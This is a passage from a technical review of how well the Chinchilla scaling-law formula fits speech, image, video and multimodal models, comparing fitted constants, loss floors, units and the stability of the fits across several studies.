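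The team also tried a simpler forecast. They fitted a power law in compute, with no constant, to the lowest loss at each of the seven budgets and extended it. All four measured losses were above this line. Some of this gap was expected, because the smaller models had far more data than was optimal for their size. The missing constant may also have contributed. This forecast was too low and the other was too high, so anyone planning a large speech model could have used them as rough bounds, though the next run might not have fallen between them.

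Predicting abilities from loss worked somewhat better. The larger models roughly continued the trends from the 64 small ones, but with consistent deviations. Speech recognition errors fell from 28.1% of words at 135 million parameters to 5.0% at 4 billion, a smaller improvement than expected from the trend. Knowledge of text improved more than expected. Grammar in speech barely improved, reaching 52.4% in the largest model, so on this measure a lower loss on acoustic codes led to almost no gain in linguistic ability.

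Starting from a text model also had mixed effects here. At 1.7 billion parameters, it improved text knowledge, but the word error rate in speech recognition was 17.3%, compared with 7.0% for the model trained from scratch. Each kind of model was trained only once, and training was unstable for those that started from text. Still, the benefit that Maimon and colleagues found with semantic units may not extend to acoustic codes.

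### Speech without tokens

Sound is continuous, and some developers would prefer not to divide it into tokens. Ramapuram and colleagues, at Apple, trained diffusion models, which are common in image generation, on speech. During training, the researchers add random noise to a stretch of speech and the model learns to remove it. To generate speech, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. These models process speech as 80 frames per second, each a list of 80 numbers giving the loudness at different pitches. In the scaling experiments, the model was given 10 seconds of speech and had to produce the next 30.

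The loss is a weighted squared error, not a cross-entropy, so it isn't measured in nats and its floor can't be read as the entropy of speech. Fitting the formula to this loss is therefore a demanding test of whether the formula's shape is general. The experiment was unusually thorough, with ten compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ operations, models from about 0.6 million to 11.5 billion parameters, and at least three random seeds for each setting. The researchers tuned the learning rate on a small model and used an established method to adjust it for each model size.

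The loss behaved regularly. At each budget it was lowest at a medium size of model, and it fell as the budget grew. The plain Chinchilla formula, however, could not get the average error below 5%. Ramapuram and colleagues needed the same kind of outer exponent that improved the fits on text:

L(N, D) = 0.0055 + (0.0638/N^0.3995 + 29.7667/D^0.5644)^0.7051

Here D counts frames. The outer exponent is 0.71, which is closer to 1 than the 0.31 to 0.41 in the recent text fits, but the model and data terms still don't simply add. When data is plentiful, the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks as 1/N^0.28.

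The best run in the scaling experiments had a loss of 0.0061, only 0.0006 above the floor. A 5% error in that loss would be about 0.0003, or half of what more scale could still remove.

#### Sound quality

Ramapuram and colleagues also generated speech and scored it automatically. One measure compares how often short sequences of speech sounds occur in generated and real speech, a rough test of whether the output resembles language. It improved with compute and showed a clear best model size at each compute budget. Meta Audiobox Aesthetics, a system that estimates how people would rate a recording, gives four scores. The two that concern content, how enjoyable and how understandable the recording is, followed the same pattern.

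The scores for production quality and complexity did not follow such curves, and neither did any of the automatic estimates of listeners' ratings of sound quality. These scores quickly reached the normal range for real recordings and then stopped improving. Even models trained with little compute could produce clean sound, which left little room for improvement through scaling. The loss on speech can therefore fall without the speech sounding any better.

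The fitted curves for the content scores level off below the scores of real speech. If the curves are right, no amount of compute would make these models' content as good as real speech. Ramapuram and colleagues warn that this conclusion depends on having chosen the right formula. SODA's losses were lower than predicted, which is a good reason to take the warning seriously.

#### A loss below the floor

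In their last experiment, a diffusion model with 16 billion parameters reached a loss of 0.0047. This is below the fitted floor of 0.0055, but the model differed from those in the fit. It received 300 seconds of speech as context instead of 10, along with extra information from Whisper, a speech recognition network. It also trained on a broader collection of recordings and generated 60 seconds at a time.

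The longer context alone should lower the floor, so the original curve may still be right for the original design, but 0.0055 is not a limit set by speech itself. The 16-billion-parameter model produced expressive speech in several voices and languages but could not stay coherent for long. Ramapuram and colleagues concluded that scaling speech-only models further is impractical with current data and budgets unless someone finds a better way to represent or model speech.

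## Does the formula fit images?

Some image models predict an image one pixel or one learned code at a time, much as a text model predicts words. Others are diffusion models, like those that Ramapuram and colleagues trained on speech. Researchers have fitted scaling laws to both kinds, but nearly all of these laws relate loss to a single variable, either model size or compute. None of the image-only studies described here published all five constants of the Chinchilla formula, but Aghajanyan and colleagues fitted the full formula to images as one of seven kinds of data.

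### Early fits to pixels and codes

In 2020, two years before the Chinchilla formula, Henighan and colleagues trained transformers on about 100 million web photographs, shrunk to 8 by 8, 16 by 16 or 32 by 32 pixels. The models predicted the red, green and blue values of each pixel in turn. The researchers also compressed 64-by-64-pixel versions with two learned tokenisers. One turned each image into 256 tokens from a list of 4,096 codes, and the other into 1,024 tokens from a list of 1,024 codes.

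For each version, they trained models of many sizes as close to convergence as they could, then fitted a constant plus one power law:

L(N) = E + (N₀/N)^α

The constant N₀ sets the size of the second term. In the table, the last two columns follow from the fitted constants.

| Version | Tokens per image | E (nats per token) | α | E (nats per image) | Reducible loss at one billion parameters (nats per image) |
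|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 pixels | 192 | 3.12 | 0.24 | 599 | 4 |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 768 | 2.64 | 0.22 | 2,030 | 28 |
| 32 × 32 pixels | 3,072 | 2.20 | 0.13 | 6,760 | 360 |
| 64 × 64, short code | 256 | 3.99 | 0.13 | 1,020 | 65 |
| 64 × 64, long code | 1,024 | 3.07 | 0.14 | 3,140 | 220 |

The fits were good, except that models with only about 10,000 parameters had losses above the curve on the larger images. Henighan and colleagues also tracked the loss on each of a thousand 32-by-32 images, and nearly all of these losses followed a curve of the same shape, so the pattern was not an artefact of averaging.

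This is the Chinchilla formula without its data term, B/D^β, which goes to zero with unlimited data. Fitting the remaining terms, E + A/N^α, estimates E, A and α but not B or β, and it can't show whether the model and data terms are additive.

Henighan and colleagues also fitted the loss against compute, which allows an indirect check of the formula. In the Chinchilla formula, with or without an outer exponent, if the best model size grows as C^a, then the reducible loss of the best models falls as 1/C^(αa). The compute exponent divided by α should therefore equal a. At 16 by 16 pixels, the ratio is 0.73 and a is 0.75, so they agree. They differ more at 8 by 8 (0.79 and 0.64) and at 32 by 32 (0.77 and 0.65), so the separate fits mostly don't combine into one Chinchilla formula. The method may explain the mismatch, since the compute fits used losses from partway through longer training runs.

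Henighan and colleagues pointed out that the separate fits also contradict each other when extended far enough. Their third curve predicts loss from the amount of data. By their estimates, most extra compute should go into larger models, so the amount of data grows slowly. Eventually the loss predicted from compute drops below the loss predicted for that amount of data, which is impossible, so at least one of the trends must stop holding. A single formula for N and D avoids this, because the Chinchilla loss can never be lower than E + B/D^β.

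### How close is "nearly perfect"?

Henighan and colleagues concluded that billion-parameter transformers are "nearly perfect" models of 8-by-8 images. The loss is only 4 nats per image above the estimated floor, a gap of less than 1%, but this still means that the model typically gives a real image about a fiftieth of the probability it should. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because their estimates of the floor span 3 nats, from 599 per image when fitted against data to 602 when fitted against compute.

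The claim doesn't extend to larger images. The compute fits imply that getting within one nat per image of the floor would take about 10²⁴ operations at 8 by 8 pixels, slightly more than Chinchilla's training used. It would take about 10³⁰ at 16 by 16 and 10⁴⁶ at 32 by 32. The paper's own per-image figure for 8 by 8 is ten times lower, which doesn't match its per-token fit. Estimates this large are very sensitive to the exponents, so they show only roughly how quickly the required compute grows with image size.

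The floor in the table also depends on the encoding. For pixels, E per token falls as the resolution rises, probably because neighbouring pixels become more alike, while E per image rises because there is more detail. The two learned codes describe the same 64-by-64 photographs, but one has a floor three times as high as the other. Both codes discard some detail, so each floor applies to the stream of codes and is not the entropy of the photographs. The two codes have almost the same exponent (0.13 and 0.14).

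### Video, captions and mathematics

Henighan and colleagues used the same method on about 100 hours of web video, cut into sequences of 16 frames, with each frame encoded in the short code from the table. The fit gave a floor of E = 1.01 nats per token and α = 0.24. This floor is a quarter of the value for single images in the same code, presumably because most of a frame can be predicted from the one before.

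Henighan and colleagues also forecast that getting within a few nats of the floor on the last frame would take a model with about 10¹³ parameters and about 10⁴ petaflop-days of compute, or 8.6 × 10²³ operations. Each number is a reasonable extension of its own curve, but with that much compute, a model that large could train on only about 14 billion tokens, or one token for every 700 parameters. They had not trained any models in that range. A formula with both N and D would have predicted a loss for this combination, probably a high one.

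Another experiment trained transformers on captions and 32-by-32 images together. For models given the caption first, the loss floor, E, was 2.0 nats per image token, compared with 2.20 for images alone. The captions can't explain this difference, because the best models got only about 8 nats of information about an image from its caption, which is less than 0.003 nats for each of the 3,072 image tokens. The two experiments used different collections of images, and that alone seems to have changed E by about 10%.

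Mathematics problems are a useful test of whether the fitted floor is the entropy of the data, because their true entropy is known. Each question has one correct answer, so a perfect model would have a loss of zero. Both fitted floors for mathematics were above zero, so they are clearly not the entropy of the data. The test problems were harder than those in training, which may explain some of the gap.

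### Classification improved near the floor

Henighan and colleagues tested whether a model close to its loss floor has little left to learn. They took their 32-by-32 image models, replaced the last layer with a simple classifier, and trained all the parameters further to classify pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. For comparison, they trained networks of the same sizes on classification alone.

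Pretraining on pixel prediction barely helped small models classify images, but it helped large ones a great deal. The pretrained models' classification loss and error rate both followed a pure power law in model size. Neither showed any sign of levelling off well past 10 million parameters, where pixel-prediction loss was already levelling off towards its floor. Models trained only on classification began to overfit at much smaller sizes.

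This is partly because an image's category accounts for very little of its pixel loss. In the fit, going from 10 million to 400 million parameters lowers that loss by only about 3%, from 2.41 to 2.33 nats per token. But naming one of 1,000 categories takes at most 6.9 nats, while the loss on a 32-by-32 image has a floor of nearly 7,000. Knowing the category would therefore lower the loss by at most about 0.002 nats per token across the image's 3,072 tokens, so a model could learn a lot about what is in a picture while its loss barely changed.

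A small reducible loss therefore means that little of the total loss can still be removed, but that small part can still matter. Henighan and colleagues also suggest that some of the gain may come simply from pixel prediction protecting large models from overfitting.

### Newer models that predict pixels or codes

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, repeated the pixel experiments with the IsoFLOP method. They objected that Henighan and colleagues had used losses from the middle of long training runs in place of final losses from shorter runs, which exaggerates the benefit of larger models. They trained models with 10 million to 449 million parameters on a collection of 300 million photographs, using one token per pixel instead of three. They did 35 runs at each of three resolutions, from 16 by 16 to 64 by 64 pixels.

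At 32 by 32 pixels, the best model size grew as C^0.55, more slowly than in the earlier work. The best models trained on more than 400 pixels per parameter, compared with about 20 tokens per parameter for text. Every model used the same maximum learning rate, which is a weakness because that choice changed the fitted laws for text.

Yan and colleagues also looked for the best model size on two practical tests, classification and image completion. For classification, they froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its internal activations. For completion, they gave the model the top half of a picture and had it generate the bottom half. They scored the completions by Fréchet distance, which compares statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). The best split of compute between model size and data was close to the best split for loss in classification, but completion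 needed more data. Extrapolated to 10²⁴ operations, their fits give an optimum of 4.1 billion images for classification and 16.4 billion for completion. Even a perfect formula for the loss would therefore give the wrong split for image completion.

To check their forecasts, Yan and colleagues trained two models with five times the compute of the largest fitted runs. They predicted a classification accuracy of 46.39%, and the model scored 46.41%. For completion, they predicted a distance of 244 and measured 240. The forecasts were accurate, but they were for test scores rather than loss, covered only a fivefold increase in compute, and were checked with one run each. Yan and colleagues didn't fit the loss as a function of N and D. They could have tried with the 35 losses they had at each resolution, although that is only seven runs per constant.

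Two other studies of models that predict image codes fitted even simpler laws:

- *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) presents a model that generates an image from coarse to fine, predicting a whole grid of codes at each step. Its loss on ImageNet followed pure power laws in model size and in compute for 12 models, from 18 million to 2 billion parameters. Neither law has a constant.
- *When Worse is Better* (2024) reports a straight line on logarithmic axes for loss against compute, over four orders of magnitude. Those models used 256 codes per image and had at most 740 million parameters, because the researchers had only about 300 million tokens and wanted to avoid running short of data.

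As with Kaplan and colleagues' laws for text, the lack of a constant term doesn't show that these losses have no floor. *When Worse is Better* also found that larger models made good use of more codes per image, while smaller models were more efficient with fewer. The tokeniser therefore affects how much a larger model helps, as well as the unit of the loss.

### What does the diffusion loss measure?

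Most newer scaling studies of image generation are about diffusion models. A diffusion model's loss is its squared error in recovering an image from a noisy copy or, equivalently, in predicting the noise, averaged over many images and noise levels.

The lowest possible loss for a diffusion model is above zero because noise destroys information. In *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2025) show that the best possible prediction is the average of all the images that could have produced the noisy one. The error that remains is the variance of those images around their average.

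The lowest possible diffusion loss depends on the noise levels and the scale of the pixel values, neither of which affects the entropy of the images. Suppose every image is a single pixel, either black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. With very little noise, a model can predict the pixel's value almost exactly, so the lowest possible squared error is almost zero. With very heavy noise, the best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25. If white had the value 2 instead of 1, the error under heavy noise would be 1. The entropy is 0.69 nats in every case.

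With one weighting of the noise levels, the diffusion loss still gives a bound on the negative log-likelihood, the quantity that cross-entropy measures. In *Scaling Laws for Diffusion Transformers*, Liang, He and colleagues (2024) calculated this bound and a more exact likelihood, and both improved with compute along curves shaped much like the ordinary loss curve. But their model works on compressed images, and they left out the constant contribution of the compression, so these values don't give the entropy of the original images.

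With diffusion models, researchers can estimate the floor, E, without training a model. This helps with curve fitting, because E is one of the hardest constants to estimate in text fits. Xu and colleagues take a noisy image and average the images in the data set, giving more weight to those more likely to have produced the noisy one. They repeat this for many noisy images, and the mean error of these averages is the floor. For large data sets, they use random subsets and correct for the bias this causes.

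However, the measured floor is not quite the E of the Chinchilla formula, because it is calculated as if the training images were the only images that exist. A model that reached it would have memorised them. The lowest achievable loss on new images would generally be higher.

### Diffusion loss and compute

Xu and colleagues used their estimate in a scaling study of diffusion models with 120 million to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on ImageNet pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. They took the lowest loss reached at each level of compute and checked how close the points came to a straight line on logarithmic axes. At one high noise level, subtracting the floor improved the correlation from 0.82 to 0.94. For the total loss, the correlation was 0.99 and the fit was

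J(F) = 0.015 + 0.3675/F^0.014

where J is the loss and F is compute. The exponent is tiny. Ten times the compute would remove only about 3% of the reducible loss, and halving it would take more than 10²¹ times the compute. Over any range that anyone could test, such a curve is almost indistinguishable from a logarithm, so the high correlation says little about whether a power law is the right shape.

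Liang and colleagues used no constant at all. They trained diffusion transformers to generate pictures from captions, using 108 million captioned images and six compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. With the IsoFLOP method, they found that the best model size grew as C^0.57 and the lowest loss followed

L(C) = 2.3943/C^0.0273

They then trained a 958-million-parameter model using 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, 250 times the largest budget in the fit. The equation predicts a loss of 0.633, and their graph shows a measured loss close to that. This is a good result for such a long extrapolation. However, their formulas call for about 690 million captioned images at that budget, so the run presumably repeated its data about six times.

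The match is only weak evidence against a floor. A curve with a floor of 0.5 could pass through the fitted law's values at the smallest and largest of the six budgets, and it would predict a loss of 0.654 for the big run. That differs from the fitted law's prediction by only about 3%, even at 250 times the compute. By Xu and colleagues' argument, the floor must be above zero, so the pure power law must eventually fail.

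The exponent also changed with the network design. In the first design, captions and image patches went through the transformer as one sequence. When Liang and colleagues switched to a design that brings in the caption through separate layers, the exponent rose from 0.0273 to 0.0385, which means that ten times the compute lowers the loss by 8.5% rather than about 6%. The images were the same, so the exponent can't depend on images alone.

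#### Loss and image quality

In Liang and colleagues' experiments, image quality improved predictably along with the loss. They measured quality with a version of Fréchet distance, which fell with compute C as 1/C^0.234. The forecast for the largest model was again close. In *On the Scalability of Diffusion-Based Text-to-Image Generation*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2024) fitted how well pictures match their captions, instead of the loss, as a function of model size, compute and the amount of data.

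Fitting image quality instead of loss avoids a problem that Xu and colleagues found when they compared diffusion methods on small photographs. A loss closer to the floor went with better images at some noise levels but with worse images at slightly higher ones. The total loss adds all the noise levels together, so two models with the same total can differ in quality, and a model with a lower total can produce worse images.

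### Would the full formula work for diffusion?

Two teams have tried the Chinchilla formula on diffusion models for data other than images, and it fitted poorly both times. Ramapuram and colleagues had to add an outer exponent to fit their speech models. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) tested it on text models of 25 million to 570 million parameters, which learn to restore corrupted words. The fit was so poor that the researchers called the formula unreliable and used IsoFLOP parabolas instead.

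These failures suggest that a team fitting image diffusion should include the outer exponent from the start, though the evidence isn't conclusive for images because the losses differ. Video research is slightly further ahead. Researchers have published a relation between validation loss, model size and compute, which is equivalent to a formula in N and D because compute and model size together determine the amount of data.

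For still images, much of the compute-intensive work is already done, because IsoFLOP runs can also be used to fit the full formula. If Yan and colleagues or Liang and colleagues released the final loss of every run, anyone could fit the five constants on an ordinary computer and see how well they predict the loss of the larger models.

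## What happens when one team fits several modalities in the same way?

Separate studies of code, speech and images differ in more than modality, such as in the network, the learning rate and the curve fitting, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of modality. A team that treats several modalities alike removes many of these differences. Two studies have done this with the full formula, and they disagree about whether images scale quickly or slowly.

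### Seven kinds of data in 2023

Aghajanyan and colleagues treated two data sets as different modalities if a model trained on the first had a perplexity on the second more than three times its perplexity on the first. By this rule, code is a separate modality from text. The other five modalities they studied were images, images with captions, speech, speech with transcripts, and molecules written as strings of symbols.

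All seven shared a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens:

- A tokeniser with a list of 8,192 codes turned each image into 1,024 tokens. When the researchers rebuilt ImageNet pictures from their codes, a standard classifier's accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.
- HuBERT and a clustering step turned each second of speech into 50 labels from a list of 2,000. Rebuilding recordings from the labels raised a speech recogniser's error rate from 2.0% to 2.3% of words on one collection, and from 3.6% to 9.1% on another.
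- Text, code and molecules went through a single byte-pair tokeniser, trained on sentences from all the data sets.

For each modality, the team trained models of seven sizes, from 8 million to 6.7 billion parameters, on 5, 10 and 100 billion tokens. (A hundred billion tokens is about 98 million images or 560,000 hours of speech.) The table gives the constants they fitted, and the last column gives the loss the formula predicts for the largest model and data set.

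| Data | E | A | B | α | β | Value at 6.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.16 | 611.91 | 4,484.08 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 1.66 |
| Molecules | 2.39 | 158.19 | 189.36 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 2.69 |
| Speech with transcripts | 2.69 | 180.68 | 234.13 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 3.36 |
| Speech | 3.02 | 154.45 | 205.10 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 3.63 |
| Text | 2.42 | 492.51 | 1,987.40 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 18.4 |
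| Images | 2.84 | 340.96 | 875.30 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 53.4 |
| Images with captions | 2.47 | 320.51 | 658.31 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 64.3 |

Judged by α, code and molecules scale fastest with model size, and images slowest. Ten times the parameters would cut the model term by 57% for code but only 26% for images. Aghajanyan and colleagues conclude that models use scale more efficiently on code and molecules.

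### Are these constants in nats?

The last column can't be a loss in nats per token. Uniform guessing would give a loss of 11.1 nats (ln 65,536) over the whole vocabulary and 9.0 nats (ln 8,192) over the image codes alone. The values for text and images are far higher, and a trained model with 6.7 billion parameters should not do worse than uniform guessing. The values are also too high to be in bits, since uniform guessing would then give 16 and 13. Rounding doesn't explain the gap either, because the missing decimals in the exponents could change the image value by at most 7.

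The constants probably describe perplexity instead of loss, though this is a conjecture because the preprint by Aghajanyan and colleagues doesn't give their unit. Its graphs of training runs have an axis labelled PPL, for perplexity. The axis is marked at 1 and 10 for speech, code and molecules, and at 10 and 100 for text and images, and the values in the table fall into the same two groups. A caption also uses L for a quantity that the main text calls perplexity.

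Another graph shows the perplexity on speech tokens of a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on speech and text together. It was between 5 and 6 for most of the training. For a model of that size trained on 100 billion tokens of speech alone, the table's constants give a value of 3.7. If 3.7 were a loss in nats, the perplexity would be about 40.

The printed fitting procedure may explain this. Hoffmann and colleagues took logarithms of both the predicted and the recorded loss, but the equation in the 2023 paper compares the logarithm of the predicted loss with the recorded loss itself. If the code did the same and the losses were in nats, the formula was fitted to perplexity (e raised to the loss). The missing logarithm could also be a misprint.

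The fitted value of E for code, 0.16, is awkward for this explanation because a perplexity can't be lower than 1, which would mean perfect prediction. The fitting doesn't prevent impossible values of E, and the formula still gives possible perplexities for all the code models in the experiment. But the code fit fails not far beyond the tested range. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model, the predicted perplexity reaches 1 at roughly 800 billion tokens, eight times the largest amount tested.

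If the unit is perplexity, the exponents aren't comparable with those in other studies, because converting loss to perplexity changes the shape of the curve, unlike converting nats to bits. Suppose we take logarithms of the table's values for models of 8 million, 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, all trained on 100 billion tokens, and pass a constant plus a power of N through them. Then α is about 0.27 for speech, 0.26 for code and 0.07 for both text and images. Code and speech still scale faster than images, but images no longer scale more slowly than text.

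A modality with a high α can still gain little from more parameters. On the perplexity reading, doubling the parameters to 6.7 billion lowers the loss by 0.059 nats for text, 0.031 for images and only 0.025 for code, because code's model term is already so small.

### How much can 21 runs settle?

Each modality has 21 runs, from seven model sizes and three amounts of data. That is about four runs for each of the five constants, far fewer than in the Chinchilla fits. Having only three amounts of data is a particular weakness. For any one model size, the formula describes the effect of data with a floor, a height and an exponent, and three points are just enough to fix those three numbers but not to test whether the curve has the right shape.

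The grid covers a wide range of ratios, from 0.75 to 12,500 tokens per parameter. This matters most for images, where α and β are equal. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* uses a standard measure of how hard it is to separate A from B. When all runs share a single ratio, this difficulty grows as 1/(α − β)². Training each model size on several amounts of data avoids the problem.

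There is also some evidence that the constants would change little if the team repeated the experiment. The main runs trained models to fill gaps as well as continue a sequence. Aghajanyan and colleagues repeated the speech and text experiments with ordinary next-token prediction, and no exponent changed by more than 0.01. Random variation between runs therefore seems to have had little effect, at least for these two modalities, though the repeat can't reveal errors that both sets of runs share.

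The parameter count is one possible shared error. The smallest, "8-million-parameter" model has four layers and represents each token with 128 numbers, so its vocabulary of 65,536 tokens takes 8.4 million parameters, while its layers have only about 0.8 million. A model trained only on speech would never use most of that vocabulary, since speech has 2,000 labels. Counting only the parameters that speech can use would shrink the smallest model to about 1.3 million but barely change the largest. If E stayed the same, α for speech would fall from 0.31 to roughly 0.25. The text exponent would hardly change, because text uses most of the vocabulary.

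Using the same training settings for every modality can also put some of them at a disadvantage. All the main runs used batches of a million tokens, but when the team tried other batch sizes, the best size depended on the modality.

Of the 2023 paper's text constants, only A is reasonably close to Chinchilla's, at 493 compared with 406. B is almost five times as large, and α is 0.18 instead of 0.34. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model, the model term is 8.4 with the paper's constants and 0.19 with Chinchilla's. The paper calls the two sets of constants similar and attributes any differences to the data, but if one fit is in perplexity and the other in nats, there was no reason to expect them to agree.

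### Three modalities in 2026

*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) fitted the formula to text, vision and audio. Its six models are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Each layer has 16 subnetworks called experts, two of which process any given token, and one more that processes every token. The models have between 457 million and 8.3 billion parameters in total, of which 259 million to 2.6 billion are active for each token.

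The text and image tokenisers each have a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens. The audio tokeniser is a neural codec that produces 40 codes per second of audio from a vocabulary of about 4,000. The researchers tested learning rates and batch sizes on the smallest and largest models, and one rule for choosing them worked well for all three modalities.

They trained each model separately on text (10 to 100 billion tokens), vision and audio (5 to 25 billion each), and on many mixtures. Their formula adds terms for repeated data and for the effects of one modality on another, but reduces to the Chinchilla formula when a model trains on one modality without repetition. The table compares the formula's single-modality constants with those from 2023.

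| Modality | E, 2023 | α, 2023 | β, 2023 | E, 2026 | α, 2026 | β, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2.42 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 1.91 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Images or vision | 2.84 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 5.67 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Speech or audio | 3.02 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 4.36 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

Images had the lowest exponents of the three modalities in 2023. In 2026, they have the highest α and the same β as audio. The text constants are much closer to Chinchilla's than they were in 2023.

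As far as we can check, the new constants pass the comparison with uniform guessing that the old ones failed. We can't evaluate the full formula because the paper doesn't list A and B. But a 12.6-billion-parameter model had measured losses of 2.43 nats for text, 6.42 for vision and 5.26 for audio, all well below the losses from uniform guessing, which would be 11.8 nats for text or image tokens and 8.3 for audio codes.

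### How stable are the 2026 constants?

The main results give α for vision as 0.50, but the appendix gives 0.57 for what it describes as the same fit. The other exponents are the same in both places, and vision ranks first with either value.

A bigger worry is how much the exponents depend on which models are in the fit. Khandelwal and colleagues first fitted their law to the two smallest models, then refitted it as they added larger ones one at a time. They used each fit to predict the losses of the 8.3-billion-parameter model.

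| Model sizes in the fit | α, text | α, vision | α, audio | Largest error for the 8.3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two smallest | 0.44 | 0.33 | 4.25 | 8.3% |
| Three smallest | 0.38 | 1.10 | 1.42 | 6.9% |
| Four smallest | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 4.1% |
| Five smallest | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 2.5% |
| All six | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.32 | not applicable |

Two sizes can't determine both a floor and an exponent, so the first row, where vision was last, is an extreme case. Even with four sizes, though, α for vision was 0.83, and audio was ahead of text instead of slightly behind. The values settle only when the fit includes the 4.9-billion-parameter model, and without a seventh size we can't tell whether they would change again.

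The fitted α of 4.25 for audio is implausibly high, yet no prediction was off by more than 8.3% of the total loss. For an audio loss of 5.2 nats, an 8.3% error is 0.43 nats, or about half of the reducible loss.

Khandelwal and colleagues also refitted the law five times, each time to a random 90% of the data. The average α, with its standard deviation, was 0.54 ± 0.07 for vision, 0.36 ± 0.05 for text and 0.33 ± 0.07 for audio. These standard deviations understate the uncertainty, because fits that share most of their data vary only about a third as much as fits to entirely new runs would. Roughly tripling them gives rough standard errors of 0.20 for vision, 0.14 for text and 0.20 for audio. Vision's α is then only about one standard error above text's, and the difference between text and audio is negligible.

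A further check is more favourable to vision. When the team left out each of the four middle model sizes in turn, α averaged 0.60 for vision and 0.36 for text, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.01. However, all these fits included the smallest and largest models, which affect the slope most. β was less stable in this check, with a standard deviation of 0.08 for text and 0.17 for audio. Vision probably has the highest α in this setup, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

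### Why did images move up?

If the 2023 constants describe perplexity, the change of unit explains some of the difference between the two sets of exponents. It doesn't explain why images now rank ahead of text, because converting the 2023 values to nats only brings the two level. Either something else moved images ahead, or their lead in 2026 is partly an artifact of the fit.

#### Tokenisers and training settings

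The image tokenisers are a plausible cause. The new one has 16 times as many codes, and the images also came from different collections. Changing the resolution alone nearly halved α in Henighan and colleagues' experiments, so a new encoding could also have a large effect. Khandelwal and colleagues expect their constants to depend on the tokenisers, but they tested only one image tokeniser.

In their survey of scaling papers, Li and colleagues suggest measuring text data in characters instead of tokens when a study compares tokenisers. For images, which have no characters, a team could count pictures or pixels. This would make the amounts of data comparable, but not the losses.

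Training settings may have contributed too. The 2026 team checked its learning rates and batch sizes on images, while the 2023 team used one batch size for everything. If that batch size worked poorly for large image models, the 2023 image exponent would be too low.

#### Captions

The 2026 vision data is all captioned images, half with the caption first and half with the image first. In 2023, adding captions lowered α from 0.13 to 0.12, so captions alone are unlikely to have raised it in 2026.

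Captions and transcripts may matter more through their effect on the loss. Khandelwal and colleagues average the vision loss over both caption and image tokens, and the audio loss likewise includes transcripts. The vision exponent therefore combines two tasks, describing images and generating them. When the researchers refitted A, B, E and the effects of other modalities for each vision task separately, they found that text data helped with describing images but hurt generating them. They did not refit the exponents, so the paper gives no exponent for image tokens alone.

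The captioned images of 2023 had the same mixture, and captions made up about 11% of the tokens. The 2026 paper doesn't give the share of caption tokens in its data. If that share was much higher, the vision loss would behave more like a text loss, and the comparison with the 2023 image models would be misleading.

#### Counting every expert

For an MoE model, N can mean all the parameters or only the active ones. Khandelwal and colleagues count all of them, including embeddings. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025), which they use as their comparison for vision, counts only active parameters in its MoE models. (The comparison is loose anyway, since its loss is an average over captioned images, documents that mix text and images, and plain text.)

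The choice of parameter count affects the exponents because it changes the size ratio between the largest and smallest models. That ratio is 18 for total parameters, 10 for active parameters and 28 for total parameters without embeddings. If the model term shrinks by the same amount in each case, vision's α of 0.50 becomes about 0.62 with active parameters and 0.43 without embeddings. The exponents for text and audio change in the same proportion, so the choice affects the comparison with 2023 but not the order of the three modalities within 2026.

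#### A narrow range of data

The vision-only and audio-only runs used between 5 and 25 billion tokens, a fivefold range, compared with a twentyfold range in 2023. Over such a narrow range, quite different exponents give almost the same curve.

Suppose that going from 5 to 25 billion tokens lowers the vision loss by 0.3 nats. Two curves that agree at both ends, one with β = 0.3 and the other with β = 0.5, would differ by only 0.012 nats at 11 billion tokens. In the team's tests, the loss varied between random seeds by less than 0.3%, or 0.018 nats at a loss of 6. Much of this noise should average out over the 30 vision-only runs, but a small systematic error could still change β a lot.

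The models also cover a narrower range of sizes than in 2023, 18-fold instead of more than 800-fold, and the smallest is 57 times as large as the smallest 2023 model. If α changes with scale, both studies' results could be correct for the models used.

#### Fitting everything at once

Khandelwal and colleagues fitted 26 constants together instead of fitting the vision-only runs separately. Five constants were for each modality, and the other 11 were for repetition and the effects of one modality on another. At each model size, 21 runs included images, and 16 of those also included text or audio. The five vision constants therefore depend heavily on how well the formula corrects for the other data in those runs.

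The correction for sharing a model with other modalities reduces the effective number of parameters by the same percentage at every model size. If sharing harms large models less than small ones, as the 2023 results suggest, vision losses in the mixtures would fall unusually quickly as the models grow. The fitted α for vision could then be too high, because it would partly reflect this effect of sharing rather than a property of images.

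## Can the fitted constants be compared between modalities?

Khandelwal and colleagues found an irreducible loss, E, of 1.91 for text and 4.36 for audio. Both values are averages per token, and a text token corresponds to about a quarter of a second of speech, while one of their audio codes corresponds to a fortieth of a second. The values therefore don't show that audio is more than twice as hard to predict. E, A and B all depend on how the tokeniser divides the data.

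Developers can change where the data is split into tokens without changing the data itself. *CoSTA* (2026) describes an experiment that applied byte-pair encoding to the output of eight speech tokenisers. On unseen speech, each doubling of the vocabulary shortened the token streams by another 3 to 4 percent of their original length. With a vocabulary of 320,000, the stream from the Mimi codec shrank to 44% of its original length. The shorter stream holds the same information in fewer than half as many tokens, so E per token should be about 2.3 times as high for the same recordings.

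### Speech floors in nats per second

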